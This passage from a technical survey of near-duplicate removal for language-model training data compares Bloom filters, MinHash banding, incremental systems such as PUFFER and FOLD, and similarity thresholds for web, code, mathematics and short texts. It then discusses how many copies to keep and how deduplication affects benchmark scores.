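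The size of the filter depends on how many false positives the engineer will accept. For a false-positive rate ε, the best number of hash functions is k = −ln ε / ln 2. The number of bits, m, needed for t n-grams then follows from

ε = (1 − e^(−kt/m))^k

According to DataComp-LM, a corpus of a trillion tokens takes up about 2 terabytes on disk, and keeping the error rate to 10⁻¹², which rules out nearly all errors, would take 6.5 terabytes of memory. The memory needed is proportional to the logarithm of the error rate, so a rate of 0.01 needs only a sixth as much, about 1.1 terabytes.

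A rate of one error in a hundred lookups sounds dangerous for a corpus with trillions of n-grams, but no single error decides the fate of a long document. Take a document with 100 n-grams, 60 of which the program has seen before. To reach the threshold of 0.8, at least 20 of the 40 new n-grams would have to produce false positives, and the expected number is 0.4. DataComp-LM limits the probability with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent random events strays from its average:

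exp(−2 × (80 − 60 − 0.4)² / 40) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹

This bound is very loose, since the binomial formula gives a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. In the developers' trial on 75 billion tokens, the program removed 20.47% of the text at each of three false-positive rates: 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

The argument is weaker in two situations. First, a document with 79 of its 100 n-grams already seen needs only one false positive among the other 21 to reach 0.8, and the chance of that is about 19%. This does little harm, since the document is almost a duplicate by the same measure. Second, a paragraph of exactly 13 tokens has only one 13-gram, so the program wrongly deletes about 1% of new paragraphs of this length.

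The calculation also depends on a correct estimate of the corpus size. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the filter is too small. The filter had a target false-positive rate of 0.001 and was sized for 30 billion n-grams, far fewer than the text contained. By the end, 91% of its bits were 1. With the ten hash functions that the formula gives for that target rate, a new n-gram would then look old about 39% of the time. Even so, the run kept 936 gigabytes of text, compared with 944 for a filter sized for 100 billion n-grams. The difference was small because the program deleted a paragraph only if it passed the 80% threshold.

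Gowtham and colleagues then used one filter for two Common Crawl releases to catch pages that occurred in both. It removed about a third of the tokens, reducing the total from 601.9 billion to 398 billion. They warn that one filter for all 116 releases would not fit in memory, so a search on that scale would need shards.

### MinHash and banding

MinHash gives each document a signature of fixed length, so a long document takes up no more of the index than a short one. Lee and colleagues used it in their NEARDUP method. They split each document at the spaces, hashed its 5-grams, and applied 9,000 further hash functions to the resulting set of numbers. They kept only the smallest value from each function, and these 9,000 values are the document's signature.

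A hash function in effect shuffles all the n-grams that occur in either of two documents, so each is equally likely to come first. The two documents have the same minimum if the n-gram that comes first is one they share. The probability of this is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number in either document, which is their Jaccard similarity. The fraction of the 9,000 signature values that agree therefore estimates this similarity.

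Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long, so Lee and colleagues cut each signature into 450 bands of 20 values. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on all 20 values in at least one band, and a program can find such pairs by grouping documents with identical bands. For a pair with Jaccard similarity s, a given band agrees with probability s²⁰ and disagrees with probability 1 − s²⁰. The probability that at least one of the 450 bands agrees is therefore

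P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This probability rises steeply near the threshold of 0.8 that Lee and colleagues wanted. Other developers have saved computation by using fewer hash functions. DataComp-LM's tests used 1,395, in 93 bands of 15, which the developers chose to imitate the NEARDUP curve. The makers of FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, used only 126, in 14 bands of 9. The formula gives these probabilities that a pair becomes a candidate:

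| Jaccard similarity | Lee and colleagues, 9,000 hashes | DataComp-LM, 1,395 hashes | FineWeb, 126 hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With FineWeb's settings, the search misses 13% of the pairs whose similarity is exactly 0.8 and flags 13% of those at 0.6, so a search with few hashes benefits from a second check on the candidates. Lee and colleagues computed the actual Jaccard similarity of every candidate pair, then the edit similarity of the pairs above 0.8. They deleted text only when both exceeded 0.8. The whole search of C4 used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of the 5.86 megawatt-hours they estimate for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original corpus.

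The method does not help find a short text inside a long page. The 100-token text pasted into a 1,000-token page has a Jaccard similarity of 0.096 with the page, as calculated in the previous section. NEARDUP has about a 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ chance of proposing this pair, and FineWeb's looser settings raise the chance only to about 10⁻⁸. If the page is twice as long as the text, the similarity is 0.49 and NEARDUP's chance is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. More hashing would not help, because pairs like these would still fail the next check, which uses their true Jaccard similarity. An n-gram index finds the copy easily if it already contains the page.

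A Bloom filter takes more space than a MinHash index. At a false-positive rate of 0.01, it uses about 9.6 bits per n-gram, or roughly 1.2 kilobytes for a document of 1,000 tokens. A MinHash index with 16 bands stores 16 numbers for the same document, or 128 bytes at 8 bytes each.

### Pipelines in current use

MinHash with banding remains the most common choice. Khan and colleagues list GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash. Developers usually run it after exact matching and before any search for repeated passages. Wang and colleagues followed this order at Tencent, deduplicating whole documents with 128 hash functions and then removing repeated passages from the rest. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small model trained mainly on Chinese and English text, describes a single MinHash search over tens of billions of documents. The model's developers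 then searched for repeated strings of any length, optionally keeping one occurrence.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection's three-stage deduplication pipeline for Beam. The first stage hashes the content of each document to remove exact copies. The second uses a MinHash search with banding to group similar documents and propose pairs that may be duplicates. The third compares the two documents in each pair by edit distance, divided by length, and removes the lower-ranked document if they are similar enough. This last stage can keep both documents when they share many n-grams but arrange them differently.

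Reflection ran this pipeline within each source and then across the whole mixture of web pages, code and other material. The engineers made it fast enough to rerun whenever they acquired new data. The stages run on ordinary processors with little communication between machines, and a run can continue if some machines fail.

Because the second stage proposes pairs by Jaccard similarity, Beam's pipeline probably leaves most short texts that also occur inside much longer pages.

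*CuraWeb* reports that a MinHash search cut a web collection from 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and a further search for documents with similar meanings cut it to 6.42 billion. Most of the reduction came from the MinHash search, but the search by meaning still removed about a fifth of the remaining documents.

### Corpora that keep growing

A developer who adds a new Common Crawl release each month has to compare it with everything already in the corpus. Rebuilding the index each time repeats earlier work, and the index soon grows too large to keep in memory. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) measured a standard MinHash index at about 6.5 kilobytes per document in *PUFFER*. The index exceeded their 900-gibibyte memory limit after 173.7 million documents, less than a hundredth of CuraWeb's starting collection.

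Khan and colleagues' LSHBloom replaces this index with one Bloom filter per band. A document counts as a duplicate if any band's filter already contains the document's value for that band. Each filter adds its own false positives. If one filter's rate is p, the combined rate for b bands is 1 − (1 − p)^b, so the engineer sets p low enough to keep the combined rate small. With nine bands and a combined rate of 10⁻¹⁰, an index of ten billion documents would take 590 gigabytes, compared with 46 terabytes for a standard index.

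Khan and colleagues tested LSHBloom on 39 million academic papers. It took three hours and 11 gigabytes of disk space, while an ordinary MinHash search took more than 37 hours and 200 gigabytes. The two were almost equally accurate on the researchers' labelled duplicates. The researchers did not test pooled n-gram coverage on the papers because it was too slow. DataComp-LM's version had taken almost three hours to process 50,000 documents. But they had rewritten every method in Python, which probably caused much of the delay. Gowtham and colleagues used a similar method written in Rust, a faster language, and took 37 minutes for a run that kept 944 gigabytes of text.

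An engineer has to choose the size of LSHBloom's filters in advance, and once the corpus outgrows them, LSHBloom starts to wrongly flag new documents as duplicates. PUFFER, which Yang and colleagues built at Zyphra, avoids this problem by storing the band values exactly. When a new release arrives, the program first removes duplicates within it. It then looks up the remaining documents' band values in sorted lists on disk, one set of lists for each earlier release, and deletes any document with a match. Finally, it saves the new release's values as a new list. Searches slow down as the lists accumulate, so the program periodically merges them. In one test, merging 64 lists took 67 seconds and made the search almost 18 times faster.

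PUFFER processed a billion documents, split across 40 releases, in about 1.75 hours as a single process. Yang and colleagues report that this was 11 times as fast as LSHBloom, which handled 600 million documents in ten hours, and 35 times as fast as Milvus, a database with its own MinHash index. These timings leave out computing the signatures, and the documents were artificial. In a fuller trial, eight machines took about five hours to deduplicate 2.5 billion real documents, or about 10 trillion tokens, from the original files to the cleaned ones.

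Yang and colleagues measured PUFFER's accuracy by comparing its decisions with those of an exact MinHash search using the same bands, and the decisions matched at every corpus size. This comparison does not show how many true near-duplicates PUFFER finds, which depends on the choice of bands. Neither PUFFER nor LSHBloom checks candidates afterwards, so one matching band is enough to delete a document. The choice of bands therefore matters more than it did for Lee and colleagues.

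FOLD links each document to its closest neighbours in a graph. To check a new document, it starts from a few points in the graph and repeatedly moves to documents more like the new one, so it examines only a small part of the corpus. Ordinary MinHash scores guide this search badly because many documents get exactly the same low score. FOLD therefore converts each MinHash signature of 112 values into a row of 4,096 bits, which produces fewer ties. On a sample of 1,500 documents, the graph then linked each document to 95% of its true nearest neighbours, up from 51%.

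*FOLD* reports speeds of 220 to 551 documents a second at 30 million documents on a 32-core machine, depending on the corpus. Recall was between 0.94 and 0.97 measured against IBM's MinHash pipeline, which found only 92% of the near-duplicates that a complete comparison found in a test of 3 million web pages. True recall on web pages is therefore probably close to 0.9. As the corpus grew, IBM's pipeline slowed from 7,823 documents a second to 139 on LM1B, while FOLD's speed stayed fairly steady.

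At its top speed, FOLD would take about three weeks to process a billion documents. Memory also limits FOLD, because it must keep the whole graph in memory while it searches. Yang and colleagues had no access to FOLD's code, so they built a similar graph with another program. That graph used about 1.6 kilobytes per document and exceeded their memory limit at 449 million documents. FOLD therefore suits a collection of tens of millions of documents that receives new material continually, and PUFFER suits one of billions that grows in large batches.

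All three systems keep whichever copy arrives first, so a poor copy in an early release blocks a better one in a later release. A developer can rank the documents within a release but cannot easily replace a copy kept from an earlier one.

Removing a dataset, for example after a licence dispute, is also difficult. PUFFER can delete the dataset's band values from the index in between 2 milliseconds and 6 minutes, depending on how far it has merged the lists. But to recover documents that PUFFER rejected earlier because they matched the dataset, the developer has to process the affected releases again. An ordinary Bloom filter doesn't even allow the deletion, because several entries may share a bit, and setting it back to 0 would erase the others.

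## Choosing thresholds for web text, code, mathematics and short texts

All of these programs need a threshold, and most developers use the same one for all types of text. A web page with a coverage of 0.8 is usually a reprint, but two source files may reach that score only because they open with the same licence. Two arithmetic problems with that score may differ in a single number and have different answers.

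### How much change a threshold allows

Published thresholds are hard to compare, because the same number allows more or less change depending on the length of the n-gram. Take two texts with M n-grams each, none of them repeated. If changes break x of the n-grams in each text, the two still share M − x out of M + x, so their Jaccard similarity is

J = (M − x) / (M + x)

Setting J equal to a threshold t gives the largest share of n-grams that can differ before the pair stops counting as duplicates:

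x / M = (1 − t) / (1 + t)

One changed word in the middle of a text breaks n n-grams. Replacing a whole block of words breaks only slightly more n-grams than the block has words. For long texts, the limits are therefore roughly these:

| n-gram length and Jaccard threshold | Scattered one-word changes | One replaced block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 words, 0.8 | 1 word in 27 | 11% of the text |
| 5 words, 0.8 | 1 word in 45 | 11% |
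| 5 words, 0.7 | 1 word in 28 | 18% |
| 13 words, 0.8 | 1 word in 117 | 11% |
| 13 words, 0.4 | 1 word in 30 | 43% |

In *Zyda*, Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024) tried both 13-word settings when they merged seven open datasets. Their threshold of 0.4 is well below the usual 0.8, but for scattered changes it is about as strict as 0.7 with 5-grams. It is much looser only when two texts share one long passage and differ elsewhere.

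### Code

*Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) cites a study that classed 70% of the files on GitHub as clones and another that found code largely repetitive in passages of one to seven lines. The second finding matters more for setting a threshold. Loops, import lists and error handling follow set patterns, so programmers who have never seen each other's work write many of the same short runs of tokens, and a coverage measure with a small n counts these runs as copying.

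Licence text can create long matches between unrelated code files. Suppose two unrelated files of 300 tokens open with the same 180 tokens of licence text and imports. Each file covers 0.6 of the other. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.42 with 5-grams and 0.41 with 13-grams, so a Jaccard threshold of 0.7 keeps both files, while a threshold of 0.4 deletes one. In files of 3,000 tokens, the same opening would cover only 0.06 of each file. Short files therefore need a higher threshold than long ones, or a comparison that ignores the opening.

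*UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drew on about 85 million GitHub repositories and rewrote licence notices in general source code before searching for near-duplicates. *Code2Doc* (Karaman and Akarsu, 2025) compared single functions instead of files, which left out licences and imports. It also deleted comments and reduced each function to the set of identifiers it uses, ignoring their order. This catches copies of a function whose lines have been rearranged, but it can also match different functions that use the same names.

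BigCode, which publishes open code corpora and models, has changed its settings over time. For The Stack, its first large corpus, it compared files as sets of single tokens and used a Jaccard threshold of 0.85. For the model SantaCoder, it switched to 5-token runs and a threshold of 0.7, which removed a further 16–20% of files, and it kept these settings for StarCoder and The Stack v2. The lower threshold alone does not explain the extra deletions, because the unit of comparison changed too. Two programs with the same settings can also give different results. Chopra's version of BigCode's method typically kept more text than BigCode's own script at every threshold tested.

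The problem grows when a corpus includes the full history of each repository. In a random sample of 306 public repositories, Chopra found that a typical history held as much text as 19 copies of the current code. For 25 mature projects the figure was 89. Exact matching removed none of this repetition, because every version of a file differs from the others. BigCode's script reduced the text to about two copies' worth, but it keeps whichever version of a file it reads first, so it kept the current version of only 40–52% of files. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest raised that share to 94%.

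Whether to delete old versions depends on what the model is meant to learn. If it is meant to learn how programmers edit code, the series of nearly identical versions is the training material, and Chopra advises against collapsing it. For 80% of their training on edits, StarCoder's developers avoided much of the repetition by using only a window of up to 32 lines around each change.

Surviving copies also inflate the measured performance of machine-learning models of code, as Allamanis showed in 2019. Karaman and Akarsu cite a finding that 15–25% of the test examples in CodeSearchNet, a widely used collection of documented functions, were near-duplicates of its training examples.

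### Mathematics

Changing one number in a mathematical problem can make a new problem with a new answer. If two 60-word problems differ only in one number near the middle, the token coverage of one by the other is 0.98 with 5-grams and their Jaccard similarity is 0.84, so a threshold of 0.8 on either measure deletes one of them. Wang and colleagues replaced numbers with placeholders before matching, which works well for templated web pages but would make all arithmetic problems from the same template identical.

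Even a threshold that sounds strict can delete most of a mathematical dataset. Vu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, prepared a searchable copy of the public text behind OPT, a language model from Meta. They removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.95, comparing sets of single words. The same rule removed very different shares of each source:

| Source | Size before (GB) | Size after (GB) | Share removed |
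|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated mathematics questions | 7.8 | 1.7 | 78% |
| Film and television subtitles | 13 | 4.9 | 62% |
| Web pages | 227.1 | 123 | 46% |
| News | 150 | 94 | 37% |
| Wikipedia | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| Patents | 22.9 | 22 | 4% |

Vu and colleagues give no reason for the differences. For the mathematics questions, the likely cause is that documents are compared as sets of single words, which ignore order and repetition. "What is 7 minus 3?" and "What is 3 minus 7?" therefore have the same set. Documents full of questions from one template also share a small vocabulary, even when the questions are very different.

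By contrast, the developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open models, removed only exact duplicates from their mathematical problems, which left about 250 million (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Programs had generated over 80% of these from templates. Questions about whether a large number is prime, or what its prime factors are, made up only 4% of the collection but accounted for 59% of the over-long solutions that one model wrote for it and 70% of those that another wrote. When the developers chose 8.1 million hard problems for a set of tutoring dialogues, 4.5 million were about whether a number was prime. They discarded every problem that contained the word "prime" or "composite".

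A similarity threshold would have been a poor substitute for that rule, because a low one would delete nearly all the variants of a template and a high one would keep nearly all of them. A limit on the number of problems from each template would suit this material better. The K2-Horizon developers believe they could make the collection much more varied, although their model's strong results on mathematics benchmarks suggest that the repetitive problems were still useful.

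On web pages about mathematics, explanation usually surrounds the formulas, which makes two pages on the same topic easier to tell apart. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a corpus of such pages, compared runs of 24 characters and aimed for the usual threshold of 0.8. Its search was somewhat stricter in practice, because with 20 bands of 13 values, the formula for MinHash banding gives only a 68% chance of finding a pair whose similarity is exactly 0.8.

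### Quotation in legal and news text

Legal and news texts can have similar coverage for different reasons. A 2,000-token court judgment might quote 700 tokens of a statute and 250 tokens from each of two earlier judgments. Its coverage by the whole corpus would be 0.6, although the judge's reasoning appears nowhere else. A 700-token news article made up of a 400-token agency story and 300 tokens of local detail would have a coverage of 0.57, and an engineer might reasonably want to delete it.

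No threshold for pooled coverage deletes the article and keeps the judgment. A threshold for coverage by a single document can, because the agency story covers 0.57 of the article and the statute covers only 0.35 of the judgment. Deleting only the matched passages would work for the article, but it would remove the law that the judgment applies.

Arakelyan and colleagues found that news also needs looser matching than most text. Legal text has received less attention. For example, the K2-Horizon developers ran a single deduplication over court opinions, parliamentary proceedings, patents and web pages, and ranked the sources to decide which copy to keep.

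### Short texts

A short text has few n-grams, so a small change has a large effect on its score. Replacing one word in the middle of a 20-word sentence leaves 11 of its 16 5-grams unchanged, so the Jaccard similarity of the two versions is 11/21, or 0.52. With 13-grams the similarity is 0, because all eight contain the changed word. Token coverage is 0.95 with 5-grams and 0 with 13-grams.

With 5-grams and a threshold of 0.8, two texts that differ by one word in the middle must be at least 50 words long to score above the threshold. In LM1B, 90% of examples have fewer than 50 tokens, so a search with these settings misses nearly all such pairs. It still catches sentences that differ only in their first or last word, because that change breaks only one 5-gram.

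Lowering the threshold or shortening n causes the opposite error, because common phrases can fill most of a short sentence. Many developers therefore treat short texts separately. Dahir discarded Somali documents of fewer than 50 words before looking for near-duplicates, which removed 102,320 documents, or 8.65% of those remaining at that stage. The *Institutional Books* project kept its short pages but did not compare those with fewer than 50 non-space characters. Its developers note that 50 Chinese characters probably contain more information than 50 Latin letters, so their minimum leaves more Chinese text unchecked.

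Discarding short documents works for web pages, where most short documents are of little use, but it would remove most of a corpus of questions or dialogue. For these, exact matching after normalisation is the safest rule. Edit similarity can also catch small variations. It is 0.95 for the 20-word sentence above, wherever the change falls.

### Thresholds in published corpora

| Text | Corpus or developers | Unit compared | Threshold |
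|---|---|---|---|
| Web and news | Lee and colleagues | 5 words | Jaccard 0.8, then edit similarity 0.8 |
| Web | DataComp-LM | 13 tokens | 0.8 of n-grams already seen |
| Web, whole documents | *Olmo 3* | 3 tokens | Jaccard 0.8 |
| Web, passages | *Olmo 3* | 500 bytes | 80% of the passage covered |
| Web, several languages | *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 5 characters | Jaccard 0.8 |
| Web, Somali | Dahir | 3 words | Jaccard 0.8 |
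| Polish print, 1800–1918 | Kocur | 5 words | Jaccard 0.8 |
| Web, papers and code together | Tokpanov and colleagues | 13 words | Jaccard 0.4 |
| Web, news, patents and others | Vu and colleagues | Single words | Jaccard 0.95 |
| Web, mathematics | *Nemotron-CC-Math* | 24 characters | Jaccard 0.8 |
| Mathematical problems | *K2-Horizon* | Whole problem | Identical |
| Code | The Stack | Single tokens | Jaccard 0.85 |
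| Code | SantaCoder, StarCoder, The Stack v2 | 5 tokens | Jaccard 0.7 |
| Code, by file type | Tu and colleagues | MinHash bands | 1, 2 or 3 shared bands |

Most of these developers chose a threshold of 0.8, although the units they compared ranged from five characters to thirteen tokens. They probably chose it more from habit than from testing. Olmo 3's rule for passages is the closest to token coverage. It removes a stretch of text when repeated strings of at least 500 bytes cover 80% or more of it.

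Few developers set different thresholds for different kinds of text within one corpus. Tu and colleagues are the clearest exception. They grouped files by 160 extensions, such as .py for Python, searched each group separately, and gave each its own threshold, which was the number of MinHash bands on which two files had to agree to count as near-duplicates.

Requiring documents to share more bands makes the search stricter. In a search with 14 bands of 9 values, two documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 have an 87% chance of sharing at least one band, 58% of sharing at least two and 29% of sharing at least three. At a similarity of 0.6, the chances are 13%, 0.9% and 0.03%. Requiring a second shared band removes nearly all the false matches at 0.6 but loses about a third of the matches at 0.8.

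Tu and colleagues then kept about half of the files in each group of near-duplicates, rather than just one. Removing near-duplicates and files already marked as unsuitable reduced the collection from 7.11 billion files to 3.98 billion. Their main training experiments compared later stages of selection, so they do not show whether the separate thresholds improved the model.

### What a lower threshold finds

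Zyda directly compares two thresholds on several kinds of text. The percentages below include a small amount of text that quality filters removed, except for StarCoder, which was not put through those filters.

| Source | Tokens before (billions) | Removed at 0.8 | Removed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (web) | 580.0 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| SlimPajama (mixed) | 605.5 | 41.3% | 60.0% |
| C4 (web) | 174.4 | 10.1% | 32.6% |
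| The Pile, uncopyrighted part (mixed) | 253.1 | 54.5% | 67.2% |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 57.2 | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 24.3 | 19.5% | 80.6% |
| StarCoder (code) | 260.9 | 1.4% | 11.3% |
| Total | 1,955.2 | 21.8% | 33.7% |

The ranking of the sources affects these shares. When two sources held the same text, Tokpanov and colleagues kept the copy from the higher-ranked one. StarCoder ranked first and RefinedWeb second.

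The lower threshold was most useful for scientific papers. The developers read samples of the matches and found that most pairs at 0.8 looked very similar, while at 0.4 they began to see the same paper in two formats, especially between peS2o and arXiv. The benefit for code is less certain. StarCoder's developers had already removed near-duplicates at 0.7, but the lower threshold deleted another 26 billion tokens of their code. Some of the deleted files may have been copies that the earlier search missed, and others may have shared little more than a licence and some standard lines.

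The developers estimated false-positive rates of 2.5% at a threshold of 0.8 and 5.4% at 0.4. These estimates are areas under the banding curve, so they assume that all similarity values are equally common, which is not true of real text. The developers also checked 4.8 million flagged pairs and found that about 3% of those flagged at 0.4 had an edit similarity below 0.4. This check tested whether the program applied the threshold correctly, but not whether two files with a similarity of 0.4 were really copies.

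Tokpanov and colleagues then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens from each version. The 0.4 version did slightly better overall, though not on every benchmark, and they released it. This is weak evidence for the lower threshold, because deduplication also changed the mixture. RefinedWeb made up about 37% of the tokens at 0.8 and 44% at 0.4, so the gain may have come from the larger share of good web text.

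Kocur's Polish corpus suggests that a threshold of 0.8 can be too high for scanned print. After a search at that threshold, about 6% of the sampled documents were still at least half contained in the training text. This was partly because the search settings gave only a 77% chance of proposing a pair at exactly 0.8, but scanning errors matter more. If 5% of the words in each of two scans of the same page are wrong, and the errors fall at random, only about 60% of the 5-grams match and the Jaccard similarity is about 0.43. Catching such a pair would require a lower threshold or shorter n-grams.

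### The case for one threshold

DataComp-LM tried different thresholds and found no noticeable difference. This is plausible for web pages, because reprints usually score far above any sensible threshold and unrelated pages far below. In Zyda, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 changed the share removed from RefinedWeb by less than one percentage point. But C4 lost more than three times as much text at 0.4 as at 0.8, so the threshold does matter for some collections of web pages.

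Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text cleaned in each of four ways. Two configurations of a Bloom filter gave average benchmark scores of 47.83% and 49.22%, while two methods that used MinHash gave 48.20% and 49.15%. This suggests that the choice of settings mattered at least as much as the choice between these methods, although gaps this small may be partly due to chance.

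According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used the same deduplication process for all its pretraining data, whatever the subject. It used separate quality filters for each subject, however, because a standard set for web pages would have removed 80–88% of the tokens from its selected web pages on mathematics, code and science. The final deduplication check, edit distance, takes account of word order and so avoids some false matches between files that share only common phrases. It does not help with templated mathematics problems, which are even more alike by edit distance than by Jaccard similarity. For the tasks used later in Beam's training, Reflection applied a stricter rule, a similarity of 0.95 over runs of seven characters.

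A single search across all domains also finds copies that separate searches miss. Tu and colleagues compared files only with others of the same extension, so when a JavaScript file was saved as both .js and .mjs, both copies remained. An engineer can combine the two approaches by first removing duplicates within each domain at its own threshold, then searching the whole corpus with a strict one.

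### Calibrating a threshold

An engineer can choose a threshold for one kind of text by labelling examples:

1. Fix the similarity measure, the length of the n-grams and the normalisation rules, because a change to any of these alters every score.
2. Search the domain with a loose threshold, such as 0.3, and record the score of every pair.
3. Sort the pairs into bands by score and draw a random sample from each band.
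4. Ask at least two people to label each pair as duplicate or distinct without seeing its score. Give them a written rule, such as "same question and same answer" for mathematics.
5. Multiply the share of duplicates in each sample by the number of pairs in the band to estimate the total.
6. Calculate precision and recall at each possible threshold, choose one, and test it on new pairs.

Sampling by band is important because almost all random pairs are unrelated, and the difficult cases lie in the middle bands. Reflection used a similar approach to test a program that finds runaway repetition in scanned pages. Such failures are rare, so it sampled more heavily from pages likely to contain them, then weighted each example to correct for the uneven sampling.

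The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that the estimates for a small collection are:

| Score | Pairs | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 70 | 68 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 50 | 22 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 200 | 10 |

There are 100 true duplicates. A threshold of 0.5 flags 120 pairs, of which 90 are true duplicates, so precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and recall is 90/100, or 0.90. A threshold of 0.8 flags 70 pairs, of which 68 are true duplicates, so precision is 0.97 and recall is 0.68. Neither threshold flags the lowest band, but omitting its ten duplicates from the total would make recall at 0.5 appear perfect.

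The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At 0.5, the program wrongly flags 30 distinct pairs and misses 10 duplicates. At 0.8, it wrongly flags 2 and misses 32. If a wrong deletion does c times as much harm as a missed copy, the total harm is 30c + 10 at 0.5 and 2c + 32 at 0.8, so the lower threshold does less harm when c is below about 0.8. An engineer with more web text than the model can use might put c well below that and choose 0.5, while one with a small set of mathematical problems would probably put it far higher and choose 0.8.

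Precision also depends on how common duplicates are. If the collection held the same duplicates but ten times as many distinct pairs in each band, precision at 0.5 would fall from 0.75 to 0.23, while recall would not change. Tuning on a balanced test set, as Khan and colleagues did, risks this kind of drop in precision.

The sample size limits how finely an engineer can choose a threshold. With 100 labelled duplicates, a measured recall of 0.68 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a threshold of 0.5 from one of 0.8 in this example, but probably not 0.75 from 0.8.

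Tu and colleagues used a comparable procedure to choose source files that contain algorithms. A language model labelled the examples, and they set aside a tenth of them to calibrate a separate threshold for each programming language. They accepted a threshold only if at least 85% of the files it selected were correct according to the labels and it kept at least 80% of the files devoted to algorithms. A developer could set similar minimums for deduplication, with a higher minimum precision for mathematics than for web text. In the invented example, a minimum precision of 0.95 would rule out a threshold of 0.5 and allow one of 0.8.

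## How many copies to keep, and the effect on model quality

After a search groups matching texts, the developer has to decide how many texts from each group to keep for training. Most developers aim to keep one, but those who search a corpus in separate parts often keep more. If ten near-duplicates fall at random into the 32 parts that the Allen Institute used for *Olmo 3*, and the search keeps one copy in every part that has any, an average of 32 × (1 − (31/32)¹⁰), or 8.7, survive. Of a hundred near-duplicates, about 31 survive on average. The number kept then depends on how the engineers divided the corpus rather than on what the text contains.

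The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), on a small Salesforce model, notes that such pipelines give extra weight to text with many copies, but far less than in proportion to the number of copies. The model's developers instead recorded how often each document occurred and used the count as one of several signs of quality.

A token-coverage program can also keep a chosen number of copies. It has to store a count with each n-gram in its index, and mark an n-gram's tokens as covered only when the kept text already contains that n-gram the chosen number of times.

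### Tencent's rule

Wang and colleagues cut documents into paragraphs, lines and sentences. They use a formula to decide how many copies of each repeated piece to keep, based on the number of copies in the corpus, C, and the length of the piece in characters, L.

They took the first part of the formula from an idealised version of suffix-array deduplication in N shards, in which a passage disappears from any shard that holds two or more copies. A copy survives only if none of the other C − 1 copies lands in its shard, so the expected number of survivors is

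g(C) = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

Wang and colleagues count copies over the whole corpus, so they no longer need shards. They keep the curve and use N only to set how strict the rule is. Their final value of N is 100/3, which makes 1 − 1/N equal to 0.97.

The second part of the formula reduces the limit for long passages, which are more likely to be templates or copied text. It multiplies by a factor that falls from 1 for the shortest pieces to 0 at a reference length L₀, which Wang and colleagues set at 512 characters:

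α(L) = max(0, 1 − L/L₀)

The number of copies to keep is then

T(C, L) = ⌈1 + (g(C) − 1) × α(L)⌉

where the brackets mean "round up". For a 256-character passage that occurs ten times, g is 10 × 0.97⁹, or 7.60, and α is 0.5. The formula gives 1 + 6.60 × 0.5, or 4.30, so the rule keeps five copies. Other cases work out as follows:

| Copies in the corpus | Kept at 32 characters | Kept at 256 characters | Kept at 512 characters or more |
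|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 33 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 170 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit on copies kept is highest for text that occurs about 33 times and falls beyond that, so a short phrase that originally occurred 100 times ends up rarer than one that occurred 33 times. This works well for menus and licence notices, which make up most of the highest-frequency pieces, but it also penalises common sayings.

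The program often keeps more copies than the formula allows. It deletes surplus pieces only where they form a continuous run of at least 100 characters, because removing isolated phrases would leave broken text. A surplus 40-character line therefore stays if the text on both sides of it stays.

### Which of Tencent's gains to trust

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from the FineWeb corpus. FineWeb's makers had already removed near-duplicates within each Common Crawl release but not between releases, so "no deduplication" below means no further deduplication. Wang and colleagues trained models of the same design on 294.9 billion tokens each, changing only the data, and averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and exam subjects.

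| Method | Tokens left (trillions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 6.28 | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated piece | 0.80 | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix array | 0.94 | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then Tencent's rule | 0.91 | 52.90 |
| Tencent's rule without MinHash | not given | 52.92 |

They report no repeat runs or margins of error, so the 0.11 and 0.13 points by which their two versions beat the suffix array are too small to be meaningful. The comparison with keeping one copy is fairer, because both methods cut and match the text in the same way, and the 0.76-point gap is larger. But over 60% of that gap comes from one benchmark, Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google. Keeping one copy gave the lowest score on both factual benchmarks. This fits Lee and colleagues' concern that strict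 deduplication could weaken a model's recall of facts, though one set of runs is weak evidence for it.

The gain over no deduplication is more credible. Applying MinHash and then Tencent's rule raised scores on all eight benchmarks, by 1.01 points on average. Tencent's rule alone raised the average by 1.03 points, but about half of that gain came from one set of arithmetic word problems, and three of the eight scores fell.

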